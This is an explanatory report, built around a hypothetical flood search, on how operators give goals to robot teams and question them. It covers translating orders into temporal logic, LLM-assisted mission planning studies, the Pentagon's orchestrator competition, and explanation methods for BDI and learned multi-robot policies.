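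1. It retrieves any suitable model that a team member already has.
2. It converts other data, such as raw laser scans, into a model.
3. It sends drones to scan whatever part of the area is still missing.

After each step, the software removes the part of the area it has already covered. Suppose the team has one model with 30 points per square metre, another with 10, and some raw scans with 20. The software uses the first model, rejects the second and converts the scans, then plans flights only for the area that remains.

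The researchers tried this outdoors with two drones. The first request sent one drone to scan an area. The second request covered an overlapping area, so the software reused the existing model and sent the other drone to scan the rest. They also simulated 2,500 requests, leaving out the flights and data processing. The time per request grew steadily as the database filled, and the share of each area that needed a new flight fell. They say the operator only has to select a region, instead of searching the database, setting up flights, and downloading, processing and combining the data. They did not measure whether this made operators faster or less prone to error.

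Reusing old data is risky in a flood. A scan from the morning could meet the requirement of 20 points per square metre but show a bridge as dry when it has since flooded. The query language lets the operator specify when the data was collected, but the worked example sets no such condition. To ask what the area looks like now, the operator would have to set a maximum age for the data. Otherwise, the software would use the morning's scan because reusing it takes fewer resources than a new flight.

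### When goals conflict

Robots often receive a new task before finishing the old one. In TIGER, each task had a priority from 0 to 10, a deadline and a location, and each agent worked on one task at a time. An agent that received a second task could drop the first, postpone it or hand it back to a coordinating program. It could also continue the first task and postpone, return or ignore the second. A rule could settle the choice in advance, for example that agents must respond to a medical emergency affecting more than ten people if its severity exceeds the priority of their current task.

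The rules can conflict. If one rule required an agent to do something and another prohibited it, TIGER followed whichever came first in a fixed order. Myers and Morley acknowledge that it couldn't detect conflicts that arose only from the consequences of following both rules. Suppose drone A has to stay with anyone it finds until help arrives, and also has to finish every street by 16:00. Neither rule prohibits what the other requires, so the software detects no conflict until A sees someone on a roof and can no longer do both.

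Different people can also give conflicting instructions. Miller describes a system in which commanders assigned values from 0 to 1 to requests for radio capacity. A commander could give weather information a value of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 when a reconnaissance task needed it from a particular satellite for a particular unit. The software usually checked the most specific rules first and used the first match. If a superior had set a different value, the software could use the superior's value or combine the two. In one example, it combined 0.5 and 0.7 into 0.6.

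Averaging works for sharing out radio capacity, because a request can be partly granted, but not for a limit such as keeping C out of the water. If one supervisor forbids a crossing and another badly wants it, there is no sensible compromise. The software should leave such limits out of the average and refer the disagreement to someone with the authority to settle it.

### Withdrawing a goal

Suppose the operator learns that firefighters have already emptied the school, and withdraws the goal of searching it. C's software had split that goal into crossing the railway, reaching the door and searching the rooms. B had agreed to hover over the crossing and watch for rising water while C used it. If the software deletes only the main goal, C may keep driving towards the empty school, and B may use up its battery watching a crossing that C no longer needs.

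To prevent this, the software has to record which goal each sub-goal serves, so that it deletes only the sub-goals that have no other purpose. For example, B should keep watching the crossing if an ambulance also depends on it. Each robot also needs a safe way to stop, so that C doesn't halt on the railway line. Its teammates then have to confirm that they have dropped their part. If the software assumed a withdrawal had been delivered as soon as it was sent, as B's software did with its warning, a robot could keep working on a cancelled goal while the operator's screen showed the robot as free.

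The operator also has to specify whether the goal is permanently cancelled. If C receives only the order to stop, its software can't determine whether to set off again when the road clears or hand the job to another robot. Myers and Morley's agents had separate actions for abandoning, postponing and transferring a task. But each task was assigned to one agent that needed no help from the others, so the prototype didn't need to handle a teammate in B's position.

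### How detailed an order should be

A high-level goal saves the operator work and lets the robots adapt when a road closes, but it makes their behaviour harder to predict. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that people usually can't save effort while still keeping track of everything the automation is doing and why. A detailed order makes the robots more predictable, but it takes longer to give and can go out of date before they finish.

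The fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of how more detailed orders affect the number of robots one operator can supervise. In the earlier example of ten robots that each work alone for 180 seconds, adding details that lengthen each order from 20 to 60 seconds would cut that number to four. To get back to ten, the details would have to prevent enough problems for each robot to work alone for 540 seconds, three times as long as before. But a vague order to an unsuitable robot can also take up the operator's time. Miller notes that delegating to a poorly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves.

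It makes sense to add detail where a mistake would be hard to undo and the robot's information may be wrong. In the flood, that applied to the river crossing much more than to the order in which A searched the streets. The operator could have taken a few seconds to add "ask me before crossing the river" to the same sentence. C would then have asked before it came near the water, provided its software turned those words into the right rule.

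## Giving goals in ordinary language

The instruction "ask me before crossing the river" protects C only if software turns it into a rule that a planning program can apply. In many systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model does part of this translation and conventional programs do the rest. Suppose the flood operator says, before anyone has looked at the bridge, "Search both banks, but don't cross the bridge until A has checked it."

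### From a sentence to a plan

The usual chain has seven steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the operator's voice into text, unless the operator types.
2. A language model proposes a task structure. Here it consists of two searches, a check of the bridge and a limit on crossing.
3. Software matches the names to objects on the map, which engineers call grounding. "Both banks" has to become two strips of land along the river, and not two branches of a savings bank.
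4. A translator writes the tasks and limits as a formal specification, which is a formula with exactly one meaning.
5. A planning program looks for a way to satisfy the formula with the available robots, batteries and routes, or reports that there isn't one.
6. The interface reads its interpretation back to the operator, in words or on the map, and the operator confirms or corrects it.
7. The robots carry out the plan, while a program compares what happens with the formula.

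Systems differ in the order in which they use formulas and language models. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which experts first turn emergency procedures into a formula, and a language model later works out the steps for each task.

The software has to resolve ambiguities in the operator's short sentence. If flying over the river counts as crossing the bridge, drone B has to wait on the near side, even though water on the road is no danger to it. The operator probably meant the limit to apply only to C. The map may also list the railway crossing as a bridge, so the software has to work out which bridge the operator meant.

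### Two meanings of "until"

Many translators write their formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over a series of moments. The flood order needs three of its operators:

- F *p*, "eventually *p*", is true if *p* holds now or at some later moment.
- *p* U *q*, "*p* until *q*", is true if *q* holds now or at some later moment, and *p* holds at every moment before that. This is strong until.
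- *p* W *q* is true if *p* U *q* is true, or if *p* simply holds for ever. This is weak until.

Let *near* and *far* mean that the team has searched the near and far banks, *cross* that C is on the bridge, and *checked* that A has checked it. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the operator's sentence could become either of these:

F *near* ∧ F *far* ∧ (¬*cross* U *checked*)

F *near* ∧ F *far* ∧ (¬*cross* W *checked*)

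With strong until, the team must get the bridge checked, even if C never uses it. Weak until only forbids C from crossing before a check.

Suppose B can search both banks from the air. With weak until, C can stay where it is and A can look for people on roofs. With strong until, A also has to fly to the bridge. If A breaks down on the way, the team fails, even though it has searched both banks and C has stayed off the bridge. The difference disappears if C is the only robot that can search the far bank and the bridge is the only way there, because C has to cross and A has to check the bridge first.

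The operator could have meant either. Someone who wants to send ambulances over the bridge later needs the check for its own sake, while someone who is only worried about C doesn't.

Both formulas also have a more dangerous fault. They are true if A checks the bridge, finds it under water, and C then drives onto it. A human driver would understand "checked" as "checked and found safe", but the translator has to write that down. Let *safe* mean that A has reported the bridge as passable. Simply replacing *checked* with *safe* in the strong version doesn't work, because ¬*cross* U *safe* can never come true if the bridge stays flooded, so the team would fail whatever it did. A better translation is:

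F *near* ∧ F *far* ∧ F *checked* ∧ (¬*cross* W *safe*)

The translator can leave out F *checked* if the check matters only for C's sake. If the bridge is flooded, C can still reach the far bank by the railway crossing. This version has gaps too, because C may cross an hour after A reports the bridge safe, when the river has risen, and "eventually" sets no deadline.

### Choosing the right formula

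The designers of a system can decide what "until" means without noticing. Chen and colleagues write ordinary tasks in a part of the logic that includes eventually and strong until but not weak until, so that a finite series of events is enough to show that a task is complete. A translator limited to this part of the logic would have to give the flood team the strong version of "until".

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) restricts a language model's output to the grammar of temporal logic. This rules out malformed formulas, but it can't determine what the operator meant, because strong and weak until are both grammatical.

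Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, break the translation into questions with fixed sets of answers, and use a classifier instead of a text-generating model to pick the answers. On three benchmarks, their translator was at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally, and used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. That would help in a van with no connection to a data centre. But when a sentence has two reasonable meanings, a benchmark that accepts only one measures whether the translator agrees with the person who wrote the answer, and the operator may intend the other meaning.

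The remaining option is to ask the user. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a language-model agent that clarifies requirements with the user as part of writing a formula in signal temporal logic, a related language that can also express deadlines and measured quantities. For the flood order, one question would be enough to choose between strong and weak until: "Should A check the bridge even if no robot needs to cross it?"

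### What a formal check proves

Software can check a plan by turning the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each event leads from one state to the next. The automaton for the original bridge rule starts in a state called "unchecked". A's check leads to "checked", after which C may cross. If C crosses first, the automaton enters a dead end. The planner accepts a plan if its events lead to a state that counts as success. "Unchecked" counts as success under weak until but not under strong until, so the mission can end without A's check only under weak until.

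The same diagram is useful during the mission. In the system from Chen and colleagues, software updates the automaton whenever the robots finish a task and finds the shortest path from there to success. If no path is left, the team can no longer complete the mission as specified, and the operator can find this out before the robots use up their batteries trying.

All of this proves that the plan fits the formula, but not that the formula matches what the operator wants, and even experts can get that wrong. Chen and colleagues say that their experts' example formula for emergencies at a chemical plant puts rescuing people ahead of every other task, but no clause in the printed formula requires the team to rescue people before fighting fires. One clause requires an inspection and a rescue eventually if someone is trapped or poisoned, and another requires the team to put out a gas fire eventually.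 A team that put out every gas fire before rescuing the trapped person would satisfy both.

A third clause, taken literally, is false whenever nobody needs rescuing and no rescue is under way, so an uneventful minute at the plant would violate it. The researchers' diagram of the task order does put rescues first, so they may have printed a simplified formula or added the priority separately. In either case, a checker that used the printed formula could not enforce that order.

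### A trial with 40 simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested their system in a simulated chemical plant with fires, leaks, damaged equipment and injured people. One operator supervised 40 robots in five groups. For each task, software retrieved the most similar procedure from a library and gave it to a language model, along with information about the robots' skills and the available resources. The model proposed one or more sequences of sub-tasks, which the operator could confirm or change. An optimisation program then assigned the sub-tasks to robots. In one 11-minute mission, the team handled 41 tasks. The operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, although the system was meant to need only occasional guidance.

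The researchers then compared it with seven other systems on missions with more tasks. Some of those systems used a language model to write each robot's actions directly. Others divided the planning between several models, or combined a model with a conventional scheduler. The new system completed 96 per cent of its tasks, compared with 76 per cent for the best of the others. The 26 per cent improvement reported in the abstract is the relative increase. The new system also finished an average of 72.6 tasks, compared with 31.3 for the runner-up.

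It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the temporal logic. Without human confirmation, the new system's plan quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. The researchers describe only two of the seven rival systems as including a human check. They tested their own system with parts removed one at a time, but didn't test a version without the logic. The results are good evidence for the combination, including the operator, but weak evidence for any one part of it.

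#### The volunteers

Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant professional expertise, planned missions at three levels of difficulty, both by hand and with the system. With the system, the non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 to 48 seconds, and the average quality score for plans rose from 7.9 to 9.0. The volunteers' success rate with the system rose from 59.4 to 87.6 per cent as they got more training, so a new operator shouldn't expect the 96 per cent from the comparison.

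The workload results all show a reduction but differ on its size. In one part of the results, the average questionnaire rating falls from 2.6 to 2.3, a reduction of 11.5 per cent. In another, ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire fall by 49 per cent, and the abstract reports the same figure as a reduction in physiological stress. The comparison was with planning entirely by hand, so it doesn't show that this system is less work than other planning software.

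#### When sub-tasks failed

Some sub-tasks failed because a robot couldn't find what it needed. In the simulation, the plan for one gas fire relied on a metal mesh, which a drone had not found after two minutes. The system switched to a plan that used water. The drone found some within 35 seconds, and a ground robot fetched and sprayed it in another 30 seconds. The system resolved all 37 events in which a resource was missing, newly discovered or closer than expected.

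The volunteers found it stressful when a resource was missing and they had to direct a search for an alternative. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose together at these times, but stayed fairly steady when the robots could carry out a plan straight away. Even if average workload falls, a supervisor could therefore still be overloaded when several plans fail at once.

In a physical trial, three operators and eight robots completed all eight tasks on a model site of 16 by 14 metres. Motion-capture equipment tracked the robots' positions, and the system assumed an unbroken radio connection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster area may not have one. If the connection dropped in the flood, C would have to treat the bridge as unchecked until A's report arrived.

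### Which errors a read-back catches

Chen and colleagues also counted why plans failed. In the systems that relied on a language model to write the robots' actions, about 44 per cent of the errors were bad assignments of sub-tasks to robots, and about 40 per cent were bad sequences of sub-tasks. That leaves about 16 per cent for tasks in the wrong order. The counts are useful for deciding what to hand over to a conventional scheduler, but they don't show how often software misunderstands what an operator says. An order like the one in the flood can go wrong in four ways, and different checks catch them:

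| Error | Example | Read-back | Formal check | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | "The bridge" becomes the railway crossing | Yes, if it highlights the place on the map | No | Only if the operator notices the wrong route |
| Dropped limit | The formula contains the searches but not the limit on crossing | Yes, if it comes from the formula | No, unless a standing rule covers the same limit | Only if C crosses early in the simulation and the operator notices |
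| Invented step | A lands on the bridge to inspect it | Yes, if it lists the steps | Only if the step breaks a rule or needs a skill the robot lacks | Often, if the operator watches |
| Infeasible allocation | B gets both banks but has battery power for only one | Rarely | Yes, if the planner's data include the battery | Yes, if the simulated battery is realistic |

A read-back has to be generated from the formula, because a language model that rephrases the operator's original sentence can produce "C will wait until A has checked the bridge" even when the formula contains no such limit. Software with a fixed phrase for each logical operator can't make that mistake, but its wording can still be ambiguous. For example, "A must check the bridge before C crosses" fits both strong and weak until. The read-back would help more if it described a case where the two differ, such as "If C doesn't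 need the bridge, A will not check it."

People can also correct grounding errors when they see what the software has recognised. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the system labelled an object a fire extinguisher, and an expert changed the label to disinfectant, which the robots needed for a rescue. In another, the system classified green smoke as a useful resource, and an expert reclassified it as a toxic gas fire. A formal check would not have caught either mistake, because it would have used the same wrong labels.

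A simulation has the same weakness. If the map wrongly lists the bridge as open, the simulated C will drive across it. Simulation is better at showing how the parts of a plan interact, for instance that C will have to wait ten minutes at the bridge for A.

Each confirmation also takes the operator's time. In the simulated chemical plant, generating the sub-tasks for a task took an average of 18 seconds, including the operator's exchanges with the language model. Read-backs, like permission rules, are therefore best kept for the riskiest decisions. In the flood order, the interface could highlight the bridge and ask about the limit on crossing, but leave out the sequence in which B searches the streets.

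### The Pentagon's orchestrator competition

The US military is paying companies to build this kind of software for mixed fleets. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a competition with up to $100 million in awards on 13 January 2026. The unit runs it with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon organisation that works on uncrewed systems. The software has to turn a commander's intent, whether spoken, typed or entered by touch, into instructions for machines. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in place of menus and programming. He also wanted the commander to understand clearly at all times what the system was doing and why.

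The competition consists of sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one is eliminated. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, and that the later stages would follow over six months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), at least two successful entries included technology from OpenAI. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said this technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. In one of these entries, another company, Noda AI, was to supply the software that controls the drones. This division would let engineers test the translation separately from the flying, although the drones could still correctly execute a mistranslated order.

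The competition was still going on in November 2026. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a 20 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a department statement that the programme had "advanced". The trade site ExecutiveGov adds that evaluators had tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different kinds of vehicle. The department plans to publish the results once the competition ends. Until then, there are no public figures for how often the entries misinterpret an order or how many of those errors the operators catch.

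## Asking a robot what it is doing and why

A robot can carry out a correctly translated order and still puzzle the operator. Suppose that, later in the flood search, drone A turns round with six streets unsearched and flies towards the van. The operator thinks its battery would last for two more streets, and drone B looks free to take over. The operator could ask A six kinds of question:

| Question | What the software looks up | Answer for drone A |
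|---|---|---|
| What is your goal? | The goal that the current plan serves | To search the remaining streets |
| What are you doing for it? | The chosen plan and the current step | Flying to the van for a charged battery |
| What will you do next? | The steps left in the plan | Wait for the new battery, then fly back |
| Why are you doing this? | The beliefs that allowed the plan | The battery is at 28 per cent, and A turns back below 30 |
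| Why didn't you hand over to B? | The reason that plan lost out | A's beliefs list B as busy |
| What would change your mind? | The plan A would choose with other beliefs | With B free, A would hand over; with a battery at 30 per cent or more, it would keep searching |

The operator can already see that A is flying towards the van, but not why. If A has handed its streets to B, the search continues without it. If A is only fetching a battery, nobody will search those streets until it comes back.

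### How a BDI robot chooses its next step

If A is a BDI agent, its software can answer these questions from stored beliefs and a library of plans. When a new goal arrives, the program first narrows down the plans. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) calls a plan relevant if its intended effects would bring about one of the agent's goals, and applicable if it is relevant and its condition is also true. If the goal is to search streets, a plan for restoring radio contact isn't relevant, while a plan for handing over to B is relevant but applicable only while A's beliefs include "B is free".

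Engineers draw the possible choices as a goal-plan tree, with a goal at the top, plans as branches and actions at the ends. A's tree might look like this:

- Goal: search the remaining streets
  - Keep searching, if the battery is at 30 per cent or more
    - Search the next street
  - Hand over, if the battery is below 30 per cent and B is free
    - Send B the list of streets, then fly to the van
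  - Change battery, if the battery is below 30 per cent and the van has a charged one
    - Fly to the van, wait for the new battery, then fly back
  - Land and wait, if the battery is below 30 per cent
    - Land on the nearest flat roof, then wait for someone to bring a battery

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, separates goals that need all of their branches from goals that need only one. When one branch is enough, the agent may choose freely or may have to take the first applicable branch in a set order. In this example, A takes the first applicable plan on the list and carries out its steps in sequence.

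Suppose A's battery fell from 31 to 28 per cent while it searched a street. When A finished the street, its program looked for a way to search the rest. It rejected "keep searching" because the battery was below 30 per cent, and "hand over" because A's beliefs listed B as busy. The van had a charged battery, so the program chose "change battery" without checking "land and wait". A turned back at 28 per cent rather than 30 because it chooses a plan only between streets.

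The tree also gives a rough measure of progress. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) divides the number of steps taken so far by the greatest number the current branch could take, counting the triggering event and the choice of plan as steps. A's battery change has five steps by this count: the event, the choice of plan and three actions. A would be 60 per cent finished when it reached the van, even if the battery change took another ten minutes. The operator can see from this figure which step A has reached, but not when A will be back.

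In many BDI systems, the operator can't look up the robot's goal. Noorunnisa, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Application of the GORITE BDI Framework to Human-Autonomy Teaming* that traditional BDI software treats a goal as an event that triggers a plan and then disappears. They tried GORITE, a framework that keeps goals as objects in a to-do list, on simulated forces in a war game. They wanted a person to be able to pause a goal, inspect and correct the beliefs behind it, and then resume it. The flood operator needed the same functions to halt C, correct its map and let it plan again. Noorunnisa and colleagues also wanted people to be able to look up an agent's earlier beliefs, which the operator needs when asking about a choice A already made.

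### Tracing an action back to its reasons

To explain why A is flying to the van, the software finds that action in A's log. It follows the tree up from the action to its plan and the goal the plan served, then reports the beliefs that made the plan applicable. The answer might be, "To get a charged battery and finish the streets, because A's battery is at 28 per cent and the van has a spare."

The log has to record which plan each action belonged to, because "fly to the van" appears in two branches of A's tree. It also has to keep the beliefs A held at the time. If B becomes free a minute after A turns back, an answer based on A's current beliefs would not explain the choice. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a system like this, where a log stores the agent's past mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects the relevant beliefs and goals on request.

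Winikoff's method also reports why the agent did not take other branches. Its answers can contain goals, beliefs and preferences. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get free coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
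- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

Someone who asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's already accepts that it was going to the kitchen. Winikoff's contrastive answer, which explains only why the agent chose one action over the other, therefore has two parts: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that card. The software leaves out any goal that both actions would have served and any condition that doesn't affect the choice between them. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full answers varied widely in length, but the typical contrastive answer got no longer once the full answer had more than ten parts.

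Winikoff assumes that the action in the question is the first one the person asking did not expect, so the software gives a shorter answer that leaves out the conditions of earlier actions. An operator who was busy with C may have missed those actions, and would then need the longer answer or have to ask a second question about what A did before.

If the interface reports the log entries faithfully, an answer from the log shows how A's program made its choice, but not whether the choice was sensible. The engineer may have set the threshold at 30 per cent so that A could get home from the far edge of town against a strong wind. A's log records the number but not the reason for it, so the operator can't tell from the answer whether a drone 200 metres from the van could safely search another street. The tree may also leave out the details of the robot's movements. If a separate controller steers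 A around a chimney, the tree still contains only "fly to the van".

When a robot works in a team, some of the reasons for its actions may be recorded in another program. *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents* (da Silva, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hospital robots in which a central coordinator forms teams and sends them plans. The robots handle known failures themselves. For other failures, the coordinator makes a new plan from scratch, translates it into the robots' BDI language and restarts the mission. It can also cancel a low-priority mission to free robots for an urgent one.

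The coordinator is not a BDI agent. If a robot abandons a delivery because the coordinator needs it for an urgent mission elsewhere, the robot's log can only show that new instructions arrived. An answer based on that log alone would be correct but wouldn't help an operator who wanted to know what the urgent mission was. The software would have to continue the trace into the coordinator's records, so the coordinator and the robot's program would need to label missions and plans the same way.

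### Four answers to "why not?"

When the operator asks why A didn't do something, the software should first check that A really didn't do it. There are then four possible answers, and each calls for a different response from the operator:

- A has no such plan. If the operator asks why A didn't recharge from the solar panels on the school, the answer is that its library contains no plan for charging there. Someone would have to write one.
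- The plan isn't relevant to this goal. A has a plan for climbing to restore radio contact, but climbing wouldn't get the streets searched. The operator would have to give A a different goal.
- A precondition is false according to A's beliefs. A could have handed over to B, but its beliefs listed B as busy. The operator can check whether that is true and correct the entry if it isn't.
- A had a preferred alternative. It could have landed on a roof, but "change battery" was also applicable and came earlier in the list. The operator would have to change the order or overrule the choice.

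If a plan has several false preconditions, the software should report all of them. Suppose the hand-over plan also required B to have at least half its battery left, and B had only 40 per cent. If the software reported only that B was busy, the operator might free B from its task and ask A to hand over, and A would refuse again.

To answer "what would change your mind?", the software has to do more than search the log. Winikoff distinguishes hypothetical questions like this, about something that didn't happen, from questions about why the agent did one thing instead of another. The software can answer a hypothetical question by rerunning the choice with different beliefs. If A believed B was free, it would choose to hand over, but it would still fly to the van. An operator who wants A to stay and search another street therefore has to lower the threshold or override the plan.

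### Finding where the operator and the robot disagree

One answer may not be enough if the operator misunderstands how the robot works. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes a method for comparing two complete accounts of what a BDI program should have done. Each side of the dialogue has its own version of the plans, their priorities, and the program's beliefs and inputs at each moment. The two sides question each other until they find a difference.

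The operator starts the dialogue with drone A by asking why it didn't send B the list of streets. A's software asks why the operator expected it to. The operator names the hand-over plan and gives its conditions: A's battery is low and B is free. The software agrees that the battery is low but replies that B has been busy since 14:02. When the operator asks why, the software reports that A received a status message from B at that time.

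The dialogue ends there because the message came from outside A's program. The operator now knows where A got its information and can ask B directly whether it is still busy. A dialogue can also end when one side has a plan the other lacks, or when they rank two plans differently. In one of Dennis and Oren's examples, a robot at a site such as a nuclear waste store inspects barrels when the person expected it to inspect a wall. The dialogue reveals that the person gave the wall priority, while the robot's program ranked the two tasks equally.

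#### What the dialogue guarantees

Dennis and Oren prove that an open question always has a permitted reply and that every dialogue eventually ends. Dialogues end because each reply either settles a point or leads back to an earlier moment in the program's history, which has a beginning. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about which action the program took, some dialogue traces the disagreement to a missing plan, a different priority or a different input.

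This last proof doesn't mean that every dialogue will find the cause. If the operator accepts that B was busy without asking how A knew, the operator may miss an old or mistaken message. Dennis and Oren therefore suggest asking "why?" about every point of disagreement and not accepting any point that is still in dispute.

The limit on the length of a dialogue is also high. It grows in proportion to the product of the number of plans, the number of conditions in each plan and the number of moments in the history. For 50 plans with four conditions each and a history of 600 moments, that product is 120,000. An operator with two other robots to supervise needs a dialogue of perhaps five exchanges, so the software has to skip the points on which both sides agree.

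#### The assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs assume that the library has a finite number of plans and that both sides apply the rules of the programming language correctly. But people forget conditions and misjudge priorities, and an operator doesn't remember the complete history of A's beliefs. Dennis and Oren leave such mistakes to future work. They also assume that the two sides don't change their accounts during the dialogue. A dialogue may find only one disagreement, so the operator might have to update their account and start again to find the next.

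Nobody had tested the method on human users when Dennis and Oren published it. Two software agents conducted the dialogues, and Dennis and Oren chose their short samples from a large number because these made intuitive sense. The proofs are strong evidence that software can locate a difference between two complete models, but they don't show that an operator would find the problem faster this way than by reading A's list of beliefs.

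### Which explanations people prefer

The tests with people mostly concern single answers. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a robot that cleans a kitchen. In one scene, the user asks it to put dirty cups in the dishwasher, but it leaves the cups on the table and goes to the dishwasher first because it needs a free hand to open the closed door.

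The participants rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful):

| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| A long list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal alone | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

The low rating for goals makes sense, because the user had set the goal. Participants were more likely to want an explanation when the robot surprised them, and each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds by about 3.3.

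Wang and colleagues then wrote two algorithms for BDI robots. One decides when the robot should offer an explanation unprompted, based on which actions usually follow each other. The other reports the conditions of the current plan and of the larger plans it belongs to, along with the coming steps up to the one that changes one of those conditions. For the dishwasher, it reports that the cup is used, the door is closed and the robot's hand is empty, and that the robot will go to the dishwasher and open it.

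In A's case, the algorithm would report the low battery and the spare in the van, because these are conditions of the plan A chose. It would leave out the important fact that B was busy, because that belongs to the plan A rejected. Winikoff's method would include this fact. Wang and colleagues tried their algorithms only in a simulated household and did not ask people to judge the explanations.

#### Trust with and without an explanation

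Winikoff compared full answers, contrastive answers and no explanation in an online study. Each participant read three scenes about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. He collected 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or rated trust inconsistently.

People trusted both robots more after contrastive answers than after full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings with contrastive answers were 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full answers, the medians were between 3 and 3.17. The medians for people who got no explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, which didn't differ significantly from either group. In two of the six scenes, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the robot had done the right thing than people who had read none.

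Preferences also depended on the scene when participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenes and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In one pancake scene, the contrastive answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what people wanted to know. Winikoff concludes that the software should contrast the robot's action with the alternative the user has in mind, for instance by letting the user name it.

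These results support giving short answers to specific questions, but they don't show that such answers help an operator catch mistakes. The robots in Winikoff's scenes behaved correctly, so higher trust was appropriate. An operator also needs explanations that lower trust when a robot is wrong. A useful test would give half the participants a robot like C, with a sensible plan and an outdated map, and count how many stopped it in time.

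### Questions about learned policies

A robot with a learned policy has no plan library or log of intentions to search. Software can instead summarise what such robots did on many missions and answer questions from the summary. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed a way to do this for robot teams. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Each robot in this work followed its own policy and could see only the nearby squares of a simulated grid.

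Suppose the flood robots had learned policies, and that C has to open a gate before it can enter the school, while B places a radio relay. The software would work as follows:

1. It takes records of real or simulated missions and lists the tasks that each robot completed, in order.
2. It combines the lists from each mission into a diagram. Each task appears once, labelled with the robots that did it, and arrows join tasks whose order is known.
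3. To answer "When does C enter the school?", it compares the points at which C did so with the other points in the diagrams. It then looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates the two.
4. It puts the conditions into a sentence, with "must" for those it classes as certain and "may" for those whose order is unclear.

C's list shows that it opened the gate before entering the school. B's list contains only the relay, and the robots have no shared clock, so the software can't determine whether B placed the relay before or after C went in. The answer would be that C must open the gate first, and B may need to place the relay.

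If the operator asks why C doesn't enter the school when only the gate is open, the software compares that situation with missions in which C entered, finds what was missing, and reports that B may need to place the relay. If the operator asks what the robots do after C opens the gate, the software looks at the tasks that follow and reports that C enters the school and B may place the relay.

#### How well the answers worked

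The method took less than a second to process 100 missions in each of four simulated settings. In a search-and-rescue setting with nine robots and seven tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones, which are things that may need to happen. A simpler method, which explained each robot separately and merged the results, produced 54 conditions. But in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that the new method found no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, too many to be of much use to an operator.

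Boggess and colleagues tested the diagrams and the answers in separate studies. In one, 20 people used summaries of the robots' behaviour to answer questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with summaries based on the new diagrams, and 3.1 with separate charts for each robot. In the other, 21 people used the answers to predict what the robots would do. They did significantly better with the new method on all three kinds of question, and rated its explanations higher on all seven measures, including understanding and trust.

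The differences in the prediction study were large, but each person answered only two questions of each kind with each method. The older method was also at a disadvantage, because it was designed for one robot and couldn't express uncertainty about the order of tasks. The study is good evidence that a team needs explanations that cover how its robots depend on each other. It doesn't show how operators would do with no explanation, or while supervising a live mission.

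#### What "must" means for a learned policy

These answers describe patterns in the missions the software has analyzed, but they don't show what the network calculates when it chooses an action. Suppose C opened the gate in all 100 missions because the gate was on the shortest route. The software could report that C must open the gate before entering the school, even if the same policy would take C through a gap in the wall if there were one. An engineer can test this by adding a gap and rerunning the simulation. The same approach can answer "what would change your mind?", at least for situations the simulator can reproduce.

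The result also depends on which conditions the engineers think are relevant. Boggess and colleagues use knowledge of the task to choose which conditions the software checks. If nobody includes the time of day, the software can't detect that C enters the school only in daylight. It may instead report another condition that happened to coincide with daylight.

An operator who has a different plan in mind can ask whether the robots could follow it. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes a method that checks a proposed sequence of tasks against the team's policy. It reports every point where the sequence fails, so the operator doesn't correct one step only to find that the next is also impossible. The method they compared it with reported only the first failure. However, the 2023 method assumes that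 a single policy with full information directs every robot. A team like the one in the flood would lose that full information as soon as C drove behind the warehouses.

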